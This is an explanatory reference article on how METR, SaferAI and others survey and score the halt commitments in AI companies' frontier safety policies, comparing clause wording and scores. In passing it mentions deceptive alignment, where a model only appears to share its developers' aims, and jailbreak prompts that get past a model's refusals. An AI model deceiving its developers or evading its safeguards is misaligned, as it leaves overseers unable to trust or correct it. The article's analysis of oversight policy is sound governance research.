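# How outside analysts assess the halt commitments in frontier AI safety policies

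## What a halt commitment says and who assesses it

A frontier safety policy sets out how an AI developer will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and what it will do if the tests find them. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Many of these policies contain a halt commitment, a statement that the company will stop developing or deploying a model under stated conditions, usually inadequate safeguards. Several outside groups have catalogued or scored these commitments.

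METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of them published theirs after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to produce a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

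AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full Seoul text, which has one line on halting. "In the extreme", the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep its risks below thresholds they set beforehand. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed this promise in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and added that regulation would have to accompany it. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether the remaining risk falls below them. A signatory may also change its approach later if it publicly explains why. The thresholds are supposed to be ones whose breach can be assessed, but the text does not name who should assess it.

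### From a threshold to a halt

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, set out the general structure of such promises in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He calls them "if-then commitments", a term he credits to an earlier paper. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that Karnofsky calls a tripwire, then the developer must have a set of safeguards in place. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer must halt, delaying deployment or development until they are.

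Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. With the model's advice, that person would have a better than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. He adds that in practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before the model is fully capable of giving such advice.

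The example contains two safeguards because there are two dangers, and policies distinguish two kinds of halt for the same reason. Halting deployment keeps a model away from users who would misuse it. Halting development addresses dangers that exist even if the company never releases the model. Thieves may take the weights, for example. METR also points out that developers can detect and correct some problems only during training, such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

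G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, makes this split clearly. It must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the required level of deployment safeguards, and pause work on the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security. OpenAI and Meta instead base their commitments on severity. A model at OpenAI's "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the instructions for Meta's two upper levels as "do not release" and "stop development".

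According to Karnofsky, such commitments are appealing partly because they do not require agreement about how soon the danger will arrive. Someone who doubts that it ever will can expect to run some tests and do little else. For the same reason, a company has to do little to keep its promise until a model reaches the threshold, and by then outsiders need to know exactly what the company promised.

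### The parts of a halt clause

Halt clauses differ a lot in wording, but any of them can be divided into six parts: trigger, action, verb, decision-maker, condition for resuming, and exceptions. An invented clause with all six in a strict form might read as follows.

> If a model completes more than half of the tasks in our published cyberattack test, and an outside team can still break its safeguards, we will stop training the model and will not release it. The safety officer gives the order, and nobody else in the company can reverse it. Work will resume only when the outside team has tried again to break the safeguards and failed. There are no exceptions.

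A company can loosen each piece separately, and the real policies supply examples.

If a halt commitment leaves out the promise to stop training, the company still cannot release the model, but it can keep making it more capable and use it internally. The commitment then restricts fewer actions, though it is just as strict about those it still covers. Amazon's policy is roughly like this. Amazon promises not to deploy a model past a critical threshold without appropriate safeguards, but METR found no matching promise about development.

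An outsider cannot tell when a halt commitment applies if its trigger is "if a model shows severe cyber capabilities that we cannot adequately mitigate" rather than a test. Microsoft uses a similar trigger, "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate". *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects complaints about such language, including that observers could reasonably differ over what OpenAI's earlier phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" covers. It contrasts this language with a UK government recommendation that thresholds rest on "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information would agree.

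Some companies set numerical thresholds, but these only partly help outside analysts. For deployment, xAI requires that its model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on a biology and chemistry benchmark. The benchmark is internal, so outsiders have to take the result on trust. Magic, a coding start-up, ties its duties to a score of 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability. It promises to halt past that threshold if it has not yet developed "adequate" tests for dangerous capabilities, and deciding whether tests are adequate requires judgement.

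A loose trigger also makes it easier to dispute afterwards whether it was met. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 newsletter article, describes a case in which OpenAI acknowledged that its measures for a new model might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework. OpenAI argued that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, which it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. There was no independent body that could settle the matter before release.

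A halt commitment may let the chief executive make the final decision and accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's framework does this explicitly. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides whether to deploy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove this power to override the group. It also finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. When a clause names no decision-maker, outsiders can't easily tell whether it leaves the decision entirely to the chief executive.

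**Condition for resuming.** Suppose the company now commits to halt "until we judge the safeguards adequate", instead of waiting for the outside team. Meta's policy forbids further development of a critical-risk model until adequate mitigations "have been identified", and Microsoft will pause until mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk". Neither policy specifies a test or an outside judge. A halt that a company can end on its own judgement could last any length of time.

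A halt commitment may include an exception, such as "unless another developer has released a comparable model". A serious argument for such exceptions is that without them, careful companies halt while careless ones take the lead. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could contain similar "escape clauses", under which a company stops adhering if a developer outside the system is close to building more capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, argues against such exceptions because if several companies measure their risk against one another's, all of them can lower their standards together.

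The marginal-risk clause is similar to the escape clause but milder. It lets a company judge its risk, or relax its safeguards, relative to what others have already released. Google DeepMind's framework has such a clause for security, which allows the company to consider a model's weights adequately protected if, for instance, their protection matches that of other models with similar capabilities.

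**Verb.** The last change is from "will" to "may, where appropriate". Stelling and colleagues report that most companies use similar discretionary language ("may consider", "as appropriate") for significant actions such as pausing development. NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but doesn't specify who would decide that a pause is necessary. Including an alternative to a halt can weaken a commitment in much the same way. In the 2024 version of its framework, Google DeepMind stated that it would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", so a hold was only one of the permitted responses.

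With all six changes made, the invented clause reads:

> If a model shows severe cyber capabilities that we cannot adequately mitigate, we may, where appropriate, delay its release until the chief executive judges the remaining risk acceptable, unless another developer has released a comparable model.

A company could keep this promise and still release a model the day after it failed every safety test. Changing "will" to "may" throughout the original clause would be enough on its own to allow this, even with the published test and the outside team left in place. The weakened version still mentions a trigger and a halt, so a reader who only checks whether a policy contains such a provision would count it.

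### Firm, conditional and absent commitments

This reference uses three labels of its own to compare the strength of halt clauses. A commitment is *firm* if the company writes that it will halt, under a trigger an outsider could check, with no stated way to avoid halting. It is *conditional* if the policy provides for a halt but makes it depend on the company's discretion, a vague trigger or what competitors do. It is *absent* if the policy has no provision for halting the activity in question. The labels apply separately to development and deployment. After the invented clause lost its promise about training, for example, the commitment was still firm on deployment but absent on development. It became conditional when the trigger became vague. The assessors use other scales, and some use none.

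The standard for a firm commitment is demanding, and a clause can narrowly miss it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy stated that Anthropic "will pause training" of a model if its capabilities matched or exceeded those of a model whose required security the company could not yet provide. The verb is strong, and the condition for resuming is fairly definite because Anthropic first had to implement a named security standard and establish that it was sufficient. But Anthropic itself compared the models' capabilities, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that they considered equally protective. Anthropic has since removed its commitment to pause, as Firstpost reported in February 2026. Cohere is the only one of the twelve companies for which METR found no halt provision of either kind.

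Firmness measures how far outsiders can hold a company to its word, but a firm clause may still be a bad one. Karnofsky warns that many of today's tests could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. If they do, a rigid trigger would halt harmless models or let dangerous ones through. Stelling and colleagues grant that discretion may be pragmatic for this reason, but they object that it prevents outsiders from predicting what the company will do or establishing later whether it kept its commitment.

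The wording of these commitments now has legal weight too. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice commit to proceeding with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53. A company that fears the fine may plausibly choose to write "may" instead of "will" in its framework.

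### Surveys and scores

Stelling and colleagues divide the existing assessments into descriptive ones, which record what the policies contain, and evaluative ones, which judge whether the contents are adequate. A descriptive survey can establish that nine companies have some provision on a subject without judging how good any of those provisions is. Evaluative assessors score policies against an ideal, and those who choose different ideals can reach different verdicts on the same clause even if they all read it correctly.

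The main descriptive work is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, first published in August 2024, with revised editions up to December 2025. METR also keeps an index of the published policies and notes that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a comparable analysis in 2024, and the UK AI Safety Institute had produced another by the end of 2025.

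SaferAI published its assessment of twelve policies in December 2025, with percentage scores on 65 criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, has published its AI Safety Index since 2024, most recently in summer 2026. The website AI Lab Watch rates companies' safety practices more generally, and Stelling and colleagues counted it among the scored assessments in 2025. In 2024 Jide Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a rubric of seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but did not apply it. Commitment trackers such as Watchtower, which analysed the OpenAI dispute in 2026, check whether companies did what they promised.

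SaferAI's 2025 study scores only the policy documents. The AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch also consider much else that a company does about safety, so its halt clause may have very little effect on its overall grade from either of them.

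## METR's surveys: recording whether a halt clause is present

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* uses the simplest method of all these assessments. METR reads each published policy and records whether it contains each of nine elements, two of which concern halting. Because this is presence coding, a strict clause gets the same entry as a loose one.

### How METR selects and reads the policies

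METR's survey covers the twelve companies that had published a policy by March 2025, out of the twenty that have signed the Seoul commitments, up from sixteen at the summit. According to METR's index of policies, six of the other eight (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had published no framework by the end of 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices. All eight have promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot contain, some of them after the summit, but METR's counts leave them out. The survey finds a halt clause in the policies of eleven of the twelve companies it covers, or eleven of all twenty signatories.

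Some documents in METR's surveys have a different subject from the rest. Cohere's framework focuses on risks to its business customers, including malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. The lack of a halt clause is less surprising in such a document than it would be in a policy about biological weapons.

METR's first halting element, "Conditions for Halting Deployment Plans", covers commitments to stop deploying models if capabilities of concern emerge before the company can put appropriate safeguards in place. "Conditions for Halting Development Plans" covers commitments to halt model development under the same conditions. A qualifying passage should therefore link a dangerous capability and a missing safeguard to a stop. The word "commitments" suggests that the company has to promise to stop, not merely mention the possibility, but METR gives no rule for distinguishing the two.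 Its definitions also do not require a named decision-maker or a condition for resuming, and they do not rule out exceptions.

METR quotes the relevant passages under each element, company by company and usually with page numbers, but does not explain why a given halting passage qualifies. Readers can still check any positive entry in a minute or two by reading the quotation. Negative entries are harder to check because there is nothing to quote. Anyone who doubts that Amazon's policy lacks a clause on halting development has to read the policy itself. METR acknowledges, in a footnote about comparing policies with regulations, that it may have overlooked a relevant element.

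The December 2025 edition also quotes regulations next to the company passages. METR cites the acceptable-risk rule in the EU's Code of Practice under both halting elements, but cites California's SB 53 only under deployment. The SB 53 provision it quotes requires a developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, but does not require a halt.

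### From three policies to twelve

The first edition, of August 2024, compared only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with a footnote on Magic. METR presented eight elements that all three policies shared, so it did not need a table showing which policy contained which element. A single element covered commitments to stop deploying models "and, if necessary, halt development". As evidence for Anthropic, METR quoted the company's broad promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. METR also quoted Anthropic's promise to manage its plans and finances so that they could support a pause.

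In November 2024 METR kept the same three policies and the same definition but used a new Anthropic excerpt, because the company had published a new version of its policy in October. The new excerpt replaced the broad promise with a series of responses to missing safeguards, the last of which was a pause in training.

METR changed the survey much more in the March 2025 edition, extending it to twelve policies, adding the table and splitting the halting element into one for deployment and one for development. Of the nine policies new to the survey, three had both kinds of halt, three had only one, and three had neither. A single element would not have distinguished Amazon, which promised only to withhold a release, from Microsoft, which also promised to pause development. In 2024 METR had justified halting development only by the danger of stolen weights, and it now added its argument about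 problems that developers can detect only during training.

In March 2025 METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight policies and conditions for halting development in seven. In December 2025 both counts rose by one. METR added xAI to the deployment list after xAI replaced its draft policy with a final one. The draft had given its thresholds as "X%" with an example figure, and xAI intended to set the real numbers later. METR added NVIDIA to the development list, but its index of policies gives no revision date for NVIDIA's document, so METR seems to have read the same text differently or noticed a passage it had missed.

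METR also newly credited Cohere with deployment safeguards and Meta with a timetable for testing, again with no recorded revision of either policy. Recording whether a clause is present requires the coder to judge whether a passage is close enough to the definition. A change of one or two in METR's counts is therefore weak evidence that companies have changed their commitments.

The latest edition of the survey on METR's list of publications, which runs to November 2026, is dated 9 December 2025. The survey still quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, although METR's *Published company policies*, a later copy of its index, lists version 3.1. The results below describe the policies as they stood at the end of 2025.

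### The results of December 2025

METR lists the companies under each element. Rearranged by company, its two halting entries look like this:

| Company | Halting deployment | Halting development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
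| xAI | Yes (not in March 2025) | No |
| Magic | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA | No | Yes (not in March 2025) |
| Cohere | No | No |

Nine policies have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Six have both, five have just one, and only Cohere's has neither.

These totals are more informative alongside other rows of METR's table. All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployed models, but those of Magic, NVIDIA and Cohere have no entry for withholding a model if the safeguards are not ready. Eleven policies describe how the company will protect its model weights, but three of these, from Amazon, xAI and Cohere, have no entry for halting development if the protection falls short. In Karnofsky's if-then structure, these policies name the safeguards but omit what happens without them.

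The table also gives reason to doubt some of the triggers. METR finds capability thresholds in nine policies, all of which have at least one kind of halt. The only other companies with a halt entry are Naver and NVIDIA, and METR finds no capability thresholds in their policies. Since METR's definition makes a halt depend on the emergence of "capabilities of concern", an outsider would struggle to say when either company's halt should begin.

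A threshold is also of little use if the company's tests fail to detect that a model has crossed it. METR warns that tests may significantly underestimate a model's abilities unless the developer makes a dedicated effort to draw them out, for instance by giving the model extra training or tools. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may score low on a test for dangerous knowledge because it refuses to answer, and a user may later find a prompt that gets past the refusal. METR finds a commitment to this kind of testing in seven policies. It records thresholds and a halt clause for Magic and xAI, but not this commitment, so their models could more easily cross a threshold without triggering the halt.

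Six policies contain all nine of METR's elements, and the same six have both kinds of halt. METR does not rank policies by how many elements they contain, and such a ranking would be a poor one. It would place G42 and Microsoft level with Anthropic and OpenAI. METR names G42 and Magic as examples of companies that had not yet trained and deployed frontier models and promised intensive testing only once their models came close to that level. Their halt clauses may have no practical effect for a long time, while a clause at Anthropic or OpenAI could apply to the next model.

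### A clear entry: Anthropic's pause on training

Anthropic's entry for halting development shows what METR accepts as evidence. METR quotes a passage from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy that applies when a model needs ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections and Anthropic can't put them in place immediately. These protections guard against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by non-state attackers. A model needs them if, for example, it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

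If Anthropic finds this ability in a model and the company's security falls short of ASL-3, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, may first approve a quicker substitute that gives the same level of assurance. The policy's example is storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no substitute is good enough, Anthropic will delete the model's weights.

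Anthropic may meanwhile be training a successor, B. The policy requires it to monitor B's capabilities during training and compare them with A's. If B is at least as capable as A, Anthropic will pause B's training until it has implemented ASL-3 security and established that this is sufficient for B.

This passage contains every element of METR's definition. The capability of concern is the one that made ASL-3 necessary, the missing safeguard is ASL-3 security, and the halt is the pause in training. Because the wording is "will pause", METR does not have to decide whether a weaker verb amounts to a commitment. But the clause stops work only on later models that match or exceed A, so Anthropic could continue training a less capable one.

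METR relies on another part of the same passage for the commitment to halt deployment. Anthropic will withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold if interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers, cannot adequately reduce the risk. It may restore the model once it can meet the ASL-3 standard for deployment. The longer excerpt that METR printed in November 2024, from the previous month's version of the policy, adds that such restrictions "should rarely be necessary" because interim protections are available.

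### What a recorded presence leaves open

Amazon and Naver have identical entries for halting deployment in METR's table, but their promises differ a lot. METR quotes Amazon's statement that it "will not deploy" a model if tests show that it meets a critical capability threshold and that Amazon's measures cannot appropriately reduce the risk. Amazon must then identify and implement further safeguards before release. Naver writes that "we should only deploy AI systems" whose safeguards have proven effective, and adds that, "in theory", there may be special-purpose systems that should not be deployed. Amazon has described a situation in which it will withhold a model, though it decides for itself whether the safeguards are appropriate, while Naver has stated a principle. Several other entries, including those for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, xAI and NVIDIA, are more open to dispute.

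Recording only whether a halt clause is present also misses changes to the clause over time. Anthropic originally promised to pause whenever its scaling outran its safety procedures. The clause that METR quoted from November 2024 onwards tied the pause to a particular security standard and to models at least as capable as the one that required that standard. The later clause is narrower but more precise, so it is debatable which is better. METR's method does not assess this, and it recorded a halt clause in both cases. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also kept their entries after rewriting their clauses between editions.

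METR also sorts its quotations by element, so the parts of one halt procedure can end up far apart. Its halting excerpts contain Meta's promise to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. METR quotes the detailed procedure elsewhere in the March 2025 edition, under deployment safeguards. If a model appears to make a dangerous scenario possible, Meta will pause development and investigate whether other barriers would still prevent a catastrophe. If it finds such barriers, it will add new scenarios to its framework and assess the model again, which may place it in a different risk category. If it finds none, development must stop until it has identified adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the halting excerpts would not learn that a pause at Meta can end because the company has reclassified the model, without any new safeguard.

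The same problem arises with who decides. METR includes Microsoft's promise to pause among the halting passages but puts the company's decision procedure under accountability. Under that procedure, Microsoft's executive officers, or their delegates, make the final decision on whether to approve a deployment. Someone who wants to know how much a halt clause binds a company has to read several of METR's sections, and preferably the policy itself.

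METR's summary can also mislead. In the December 2025 edition, METR writes that the policies "establish conditions for halting development and deployment", without mentioning that some companies lack one or both. The wording comes from the first edition, where it was accurate, and the same paragraph still refers to "all three policies". In the conclusion, METR likewise describes the frameworks as committing to a halt if safeguards fall short of predefined standards. Anyone who quoted these lines would credit Cohere with a commitment METR did not find and present Naver's "should" as a promise. The table is a better source than the summary, and the excerpts are the best source on any single company.

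Some of these limits follow from METR's purpose. METR describes the survey as "descriptive, not prescriptive". It says that listing a policy in its index is not an endorsement, and it hopes that access to the documents will lead to "dialogue, comparison, and critique". The index also directs readers to criticism, including an article published by the Federation of American Scientists on vague risk thresholds and insufficiently cautious safeguards.

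The surveys by the Frontier Model Forum and the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) are also descriptive, so finding a halt provision in either would not show that the provision is strict.

### METR's ties to the companies

METR helped create the kind of document it surveys. In September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it published a post that set out the basic components of responsible scaling policies and explained why METR found them promising for reducing catastrophic risks. METR's *Featured Research* page states that it has since advised developers on their policies. METR has also written example frameworks. One of them, for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier, has a section headed "Halting development and deployment".

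METR offers these examples as illustrations, not recommendations, but companies may still have borrowed from them. If they did, METR would later find in their policies an element it had suggested itself. The high count of halt clauses may therefore partly reflect a common template rather than eleven companies independently concluding that they should be ready to stop.

METR also works with many of the companies it surveys. It has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon to pilot risk assessments, and it reports that these companies and xAI have given it free access to their models. It does not accept payment for its risk assessments. In 2026 it reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports and tested the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, according to METR's list of publications.

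An organisation that depends on companies for access might hesitate to criticise them. METR has little opportunity for favouritism in the survey, because it awards no grades and prints the evidence for each positive entry, but it could still read a partner's ambiguous passage generously. All five partners in the pilots have at least one halt entry, as do six of the other seven companies. This shows no sign of favouritism, though a comparison of only twelve companies could hardly detect any.

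## SaferAI's ratings: scoring how binding a halt clause is

SaferAI, based in France, grades the policies of the twelve companies that METR surveyed. It gives each company's halt clause a percentage, and a clause that says "may" should score less than one that says "will". No company scores more than 50% for its commitment to halt in the main results of the study by Stelling and colleagues, first published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026.

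### How the study works

Stelling and colleagues score each policy on 65 criteria, for 780 scores in all. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating (reducing) them, and governance. For each score, the researchers quote the passages they relied on, explain their reasoning and suggest improvements. They do this for low scores too, so a reader who doubts that a policy lacks something can at least see what they looked for.

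One researcher scored the first three groups, which include the criterion on halting, and another scored governance. Two more researchers then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and consistency between companies, but didn't score the policies themselves. The study gives no figure for how often they disagreed, so outsiders can't tell how closely a second team would reproduce the scores.

The scale has seven values:

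| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0% | The policy does not mention the subject |
| 10% | The policy barely acknowledges it |
| 25% | The policy addresses it in part, with few details |
| 50% | The policy has a structured approach, but important gaps remain |
| 75% | The policy covers it in substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | The policy covers it comprehensively, including unusual cases |
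| 100% | The policy meets the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the two ends of the scale because, according to the study, distinguishing no mention from a passing mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling policies.

Discretionary language lowers a score, though by no fixed amount. Stelling and colleagues argue that a policy should let outsiders examine a company's plans before the danger arrives, which is hard if the company has only said what it "may consider". For some criteria they accept outside audits in place of a firm promise, since an auditor can check what the company does.

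### Measured risk and measured control

The criteria come from a framework for managing AI risk that Siméon Campos and colleagues published in 2025. It combines methods from aviation, nuclear power and banking with the practices of AI companies. Stelling and colleagues summarise it as a chain of steps ending with a halt.

A company first states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Ideally it states this as a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. The company can't measure this risk directly before it releases a model, so it chooses two measurable substitutes. A key risk indicator shows how dangerous the model is, for example by its score on a test of hacking ability. A key control indicator shows how well the safeguards work, for example by the share of jailbreaks (attempts to trick the model into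 ignoring its safeguards) that succeed.

The company then sets a threshold for each indicator and links the two. Suppose it decides that a model scoring above 50 percent on the hacking test is acceptable only if fewer than 1 in 100 jailbreak attempts succeed. If a new model scores 60 percent and 3 in 100 attempts succeed, the company must stop developing or deploying it until better safeguards bring the rate below 1 in 100. The company should also have explained beforehand why these thresholds keep the risk within its tolerance, with a margin for error.

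This has the same structure as Karnofsky's if-then commitments, but requires the company to measure the danger and the safeguards and derive the thresholds from a stated risk tolerance. All twelve policies fall far short of this standard. According to Stelling and colleagues, no company states its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Eight of the twelve score 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds, and none scores above 10% for numerical thresholds on safeguards against misuse.

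The study's last finding, that no company sets a measurable threshold for such safeguards, is debatable. xAI's requirement that its model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries looks like one. Still, most companies that promise to halt when their safeguards are inadequate have not defined "adequate" in numbers.

### The criterion on halting

Criterion 2.2.4 asks whether a company has a policy of putting development on hold if it can't reach the required control threshold. The checklist has three items:

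- If the company cannot show that it has met a control threshold, it commits to pausing development "and/or" deployment until it has put sufficient controls in place.
- It describes how it will pause development before the risk becomes unacceptable, or gives credible plans for working this out.
- It describes how it will withdraw a model that it has already deployed.

The first item puts the burden of proof on the company, so an untested safeguard counts as missing even if it would have worked. It also specifies when work may resume, which several of the real clauses leave to the company's judgement.

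The second item is there because a company may already hold weights it can't protect if it starts planning a pause only after a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The third covers dangers the company discovers after release, when a promise not to deploy no longer helps.

The checklist does not say how much each item counts. It also leaves unclear whether a company must promise to stop training or only to withhold a release, which is the most important distinction between halt clauses. Because the first item says "and/or", a promise to withhold a release would seem to be enough. In practice, though, Stelling and colleagues mark Amazon down for promising only to withhold a release.

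### The twelve scores

The table gives each company's score on this criterion next to its overall score.

| Company | Halting (criterion 2.2.4) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 33% |
| G42 | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | 50% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | 50% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 16% |
| Magic | 25% | 11% |
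| Naver | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 8% |

Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 25%. They quote four passages in which Amazon says it will not deploy a model past a critical threshold without appropriate safeguards. The wording is firm in all four, but Amazon doesn't commit to stopping development. The researchers also find it unclear whether "deploy" includes use inside the company, because one passage says only that the model "will not be publicly deployed". Amazon's staff might therefore still be able to use a model that failed its safety tests.

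SaferAI credits OpenAI for committing to "halt further development" at the Critical level, but marks it down because its policy does not address withdrawing a model after release.

The study assesses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. It credits the promise to pause the training of more capable models and notes that the policy lists withdrawing a deployed model as a last resort. It criticizes the weaker language about deployment, where Anthropic promises to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". A company could keep that promise by adding a filter while still selling the model.

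Anthropic also promises to develop and rehearse procedures for pausing training. This is relevant to the second item of the checklist, but Stelling and colleagues discuss it under a governance criterion on emergencies. They give it 50% there, partly because Anthropic says it "will develop" the procedures and describes no existing ones.

Meta commits clearly to stopping development if its safeguards fail. The study criticizes the trigger, since a model reaches Meta's threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the dangerous scenarios in the policy. Suppose a new Meta model could run a large cyberattack from start to finish, but a rival's public model could already do the same. Meta could argue that its model does not uniquely enable the attack, and its commitment to stop would not apply.

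xAI's clause is much weaker. The company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Stelling and colleagues call this heavily hedged, and yet xAI receives the same 50% as Meta, and twice as much as Amazon receives for saying what it "will not" do. One possible explanation is that a shutdown speaks to the third item of the checklist, on withdrawing a deployed model, which Amazon's clause does not cover. If so, a high score can reflect how many situations a clause covers as well as how firmly it binds the company in any of them.

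The study describes Microsoft's trigger for a pause as vague. NVIDIA mentions pausing "when necessary", and Magic's halt depends on whether its tests are "adequate", so a score of 25% for each is unsurprising. Naver says only what it "should" deploy, which fits the description of 10% as bare acknowledgement. Google DeepMind also gets 10%, and the study notes elsewhere that its policy relies more on discretionary phrasing than Meta's. Cohere's zero means its policy does not mention halting.

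G42's 25% score is harder to reconcile with its policy, which provides for both kinds of halt and requires the company to carry them out.

### Two sets of figures

The scores above follow the study's main text, in which four companies share the highest score of 50%. A table in the appendix lists different scores for two of them, 75% for Meta and 25% for OpenAI. A summary in the appendix also praises Meta as the only company with both a clear commitment to halt and a clear process for deciding on it.

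The group scores show which figures the main results use. The criterion makes up 13% of the group on risk analysis and evaluation, so changing it by 25 points moves the group score by about 3 points. Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI 28% and Meta 27% for this group in their main results, but 25% and 30% in the appendix table. These differences are what one would expect if the researchers had raised OpenAI's score on the criterion from 25% to 50%, lowered Meta's from 75% to 50%, and not updated the appendix table. (Google DeepMind's group score also differs, but because of another criterion.) Several totals in the appendix also match the ratings SaferAI published in July 2025, including 35% for Anthropic and 22% for Meta.

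Anyone who quotes the appendix table would report that Meta had by far the best halt commitment and OpenAI an average one, but the main text rates them equally. Each company's rating changed by a whole step on the scale, which shows how much the ratings depend on judgement. The study mentions policy revisions during the assessment only for xAI and Google DeepMind, so the researchers most likely changed their minds about the same wording in OpenAI's and Meta's policies.

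### Where the rest of a halt clause is scored

Criterion 2.2.4 directly covers only two of the six parts of a halt clause, the action and the condition for resuming. Stelling and colleagues assess most of the others under separate criteria.

| Part of the clause | Where the study scores it | Share of the total score |
|---|---|---|
| Action and condition for resuming | Policy to put development on hold (2.2.4) | 3.25% |
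| Trigger | Risk thresholds, in words and in numbers (2.2.1.1 and 2.2.1.2) | 4.4% |
| Exceptions that depend on competitors | Justification that the thresholds keep risk within the tolerance (2.2.3) | 3.25% |
| Decision-maker | Rules for deciding whether to proceed (4.1.3) | 1.6% |
| Verb | No criterion of its own, but affects all scores | – |

This division has some odd results. The criterion on deciding whether to proceed measures how clearly a company describes its decision process, so a company can score well by stating plainly that its chief executive may overrule everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI both score 75% on it, although both leave the final decision to their leadership. Other governance criteria cover checks on leadership's power. OpenAI scores 90% for board oversight because a committee of its board can review decisions and the board itself can reverse them.

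The division between criteria is also inconsistent. Stelling and colleagues criticise OpenAI and Anthropic for marginal-risk clauses under criterion 2.2.3, but they count Meta's words "uniquely enable" against it under 2.2.4. Both kinds of wording make a company's duty depend on what others have released. Meta's 50% therefore includes a penalty that OpenAI and Anthropic receive under 2.2.3. Readers have to combine several scores to judge how firmly a company has bound itself.

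### How little a halt clause affects the total

The weight of the criterion follows from its place in the scoring system. Risk analysis and evaluation makes up 25% of the total. Within that group, 65% goes to putting the risk tolerance into practice, and 20% of that goes to criterion 2.2.4:

25% × 65% × 20% = 3.25%

A company that went from 50% to zero on this criterion would lose half of 3.25 points, or about 1.6 points out of 100. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy removed its unilateral commitment to pause. Stelling and colleagues finished their scoring before that version appeared and have not scored it. If version 3 scored zero for halting and the same as before on everything else, Anthropic's total would fall from about 34% to just under 33%.

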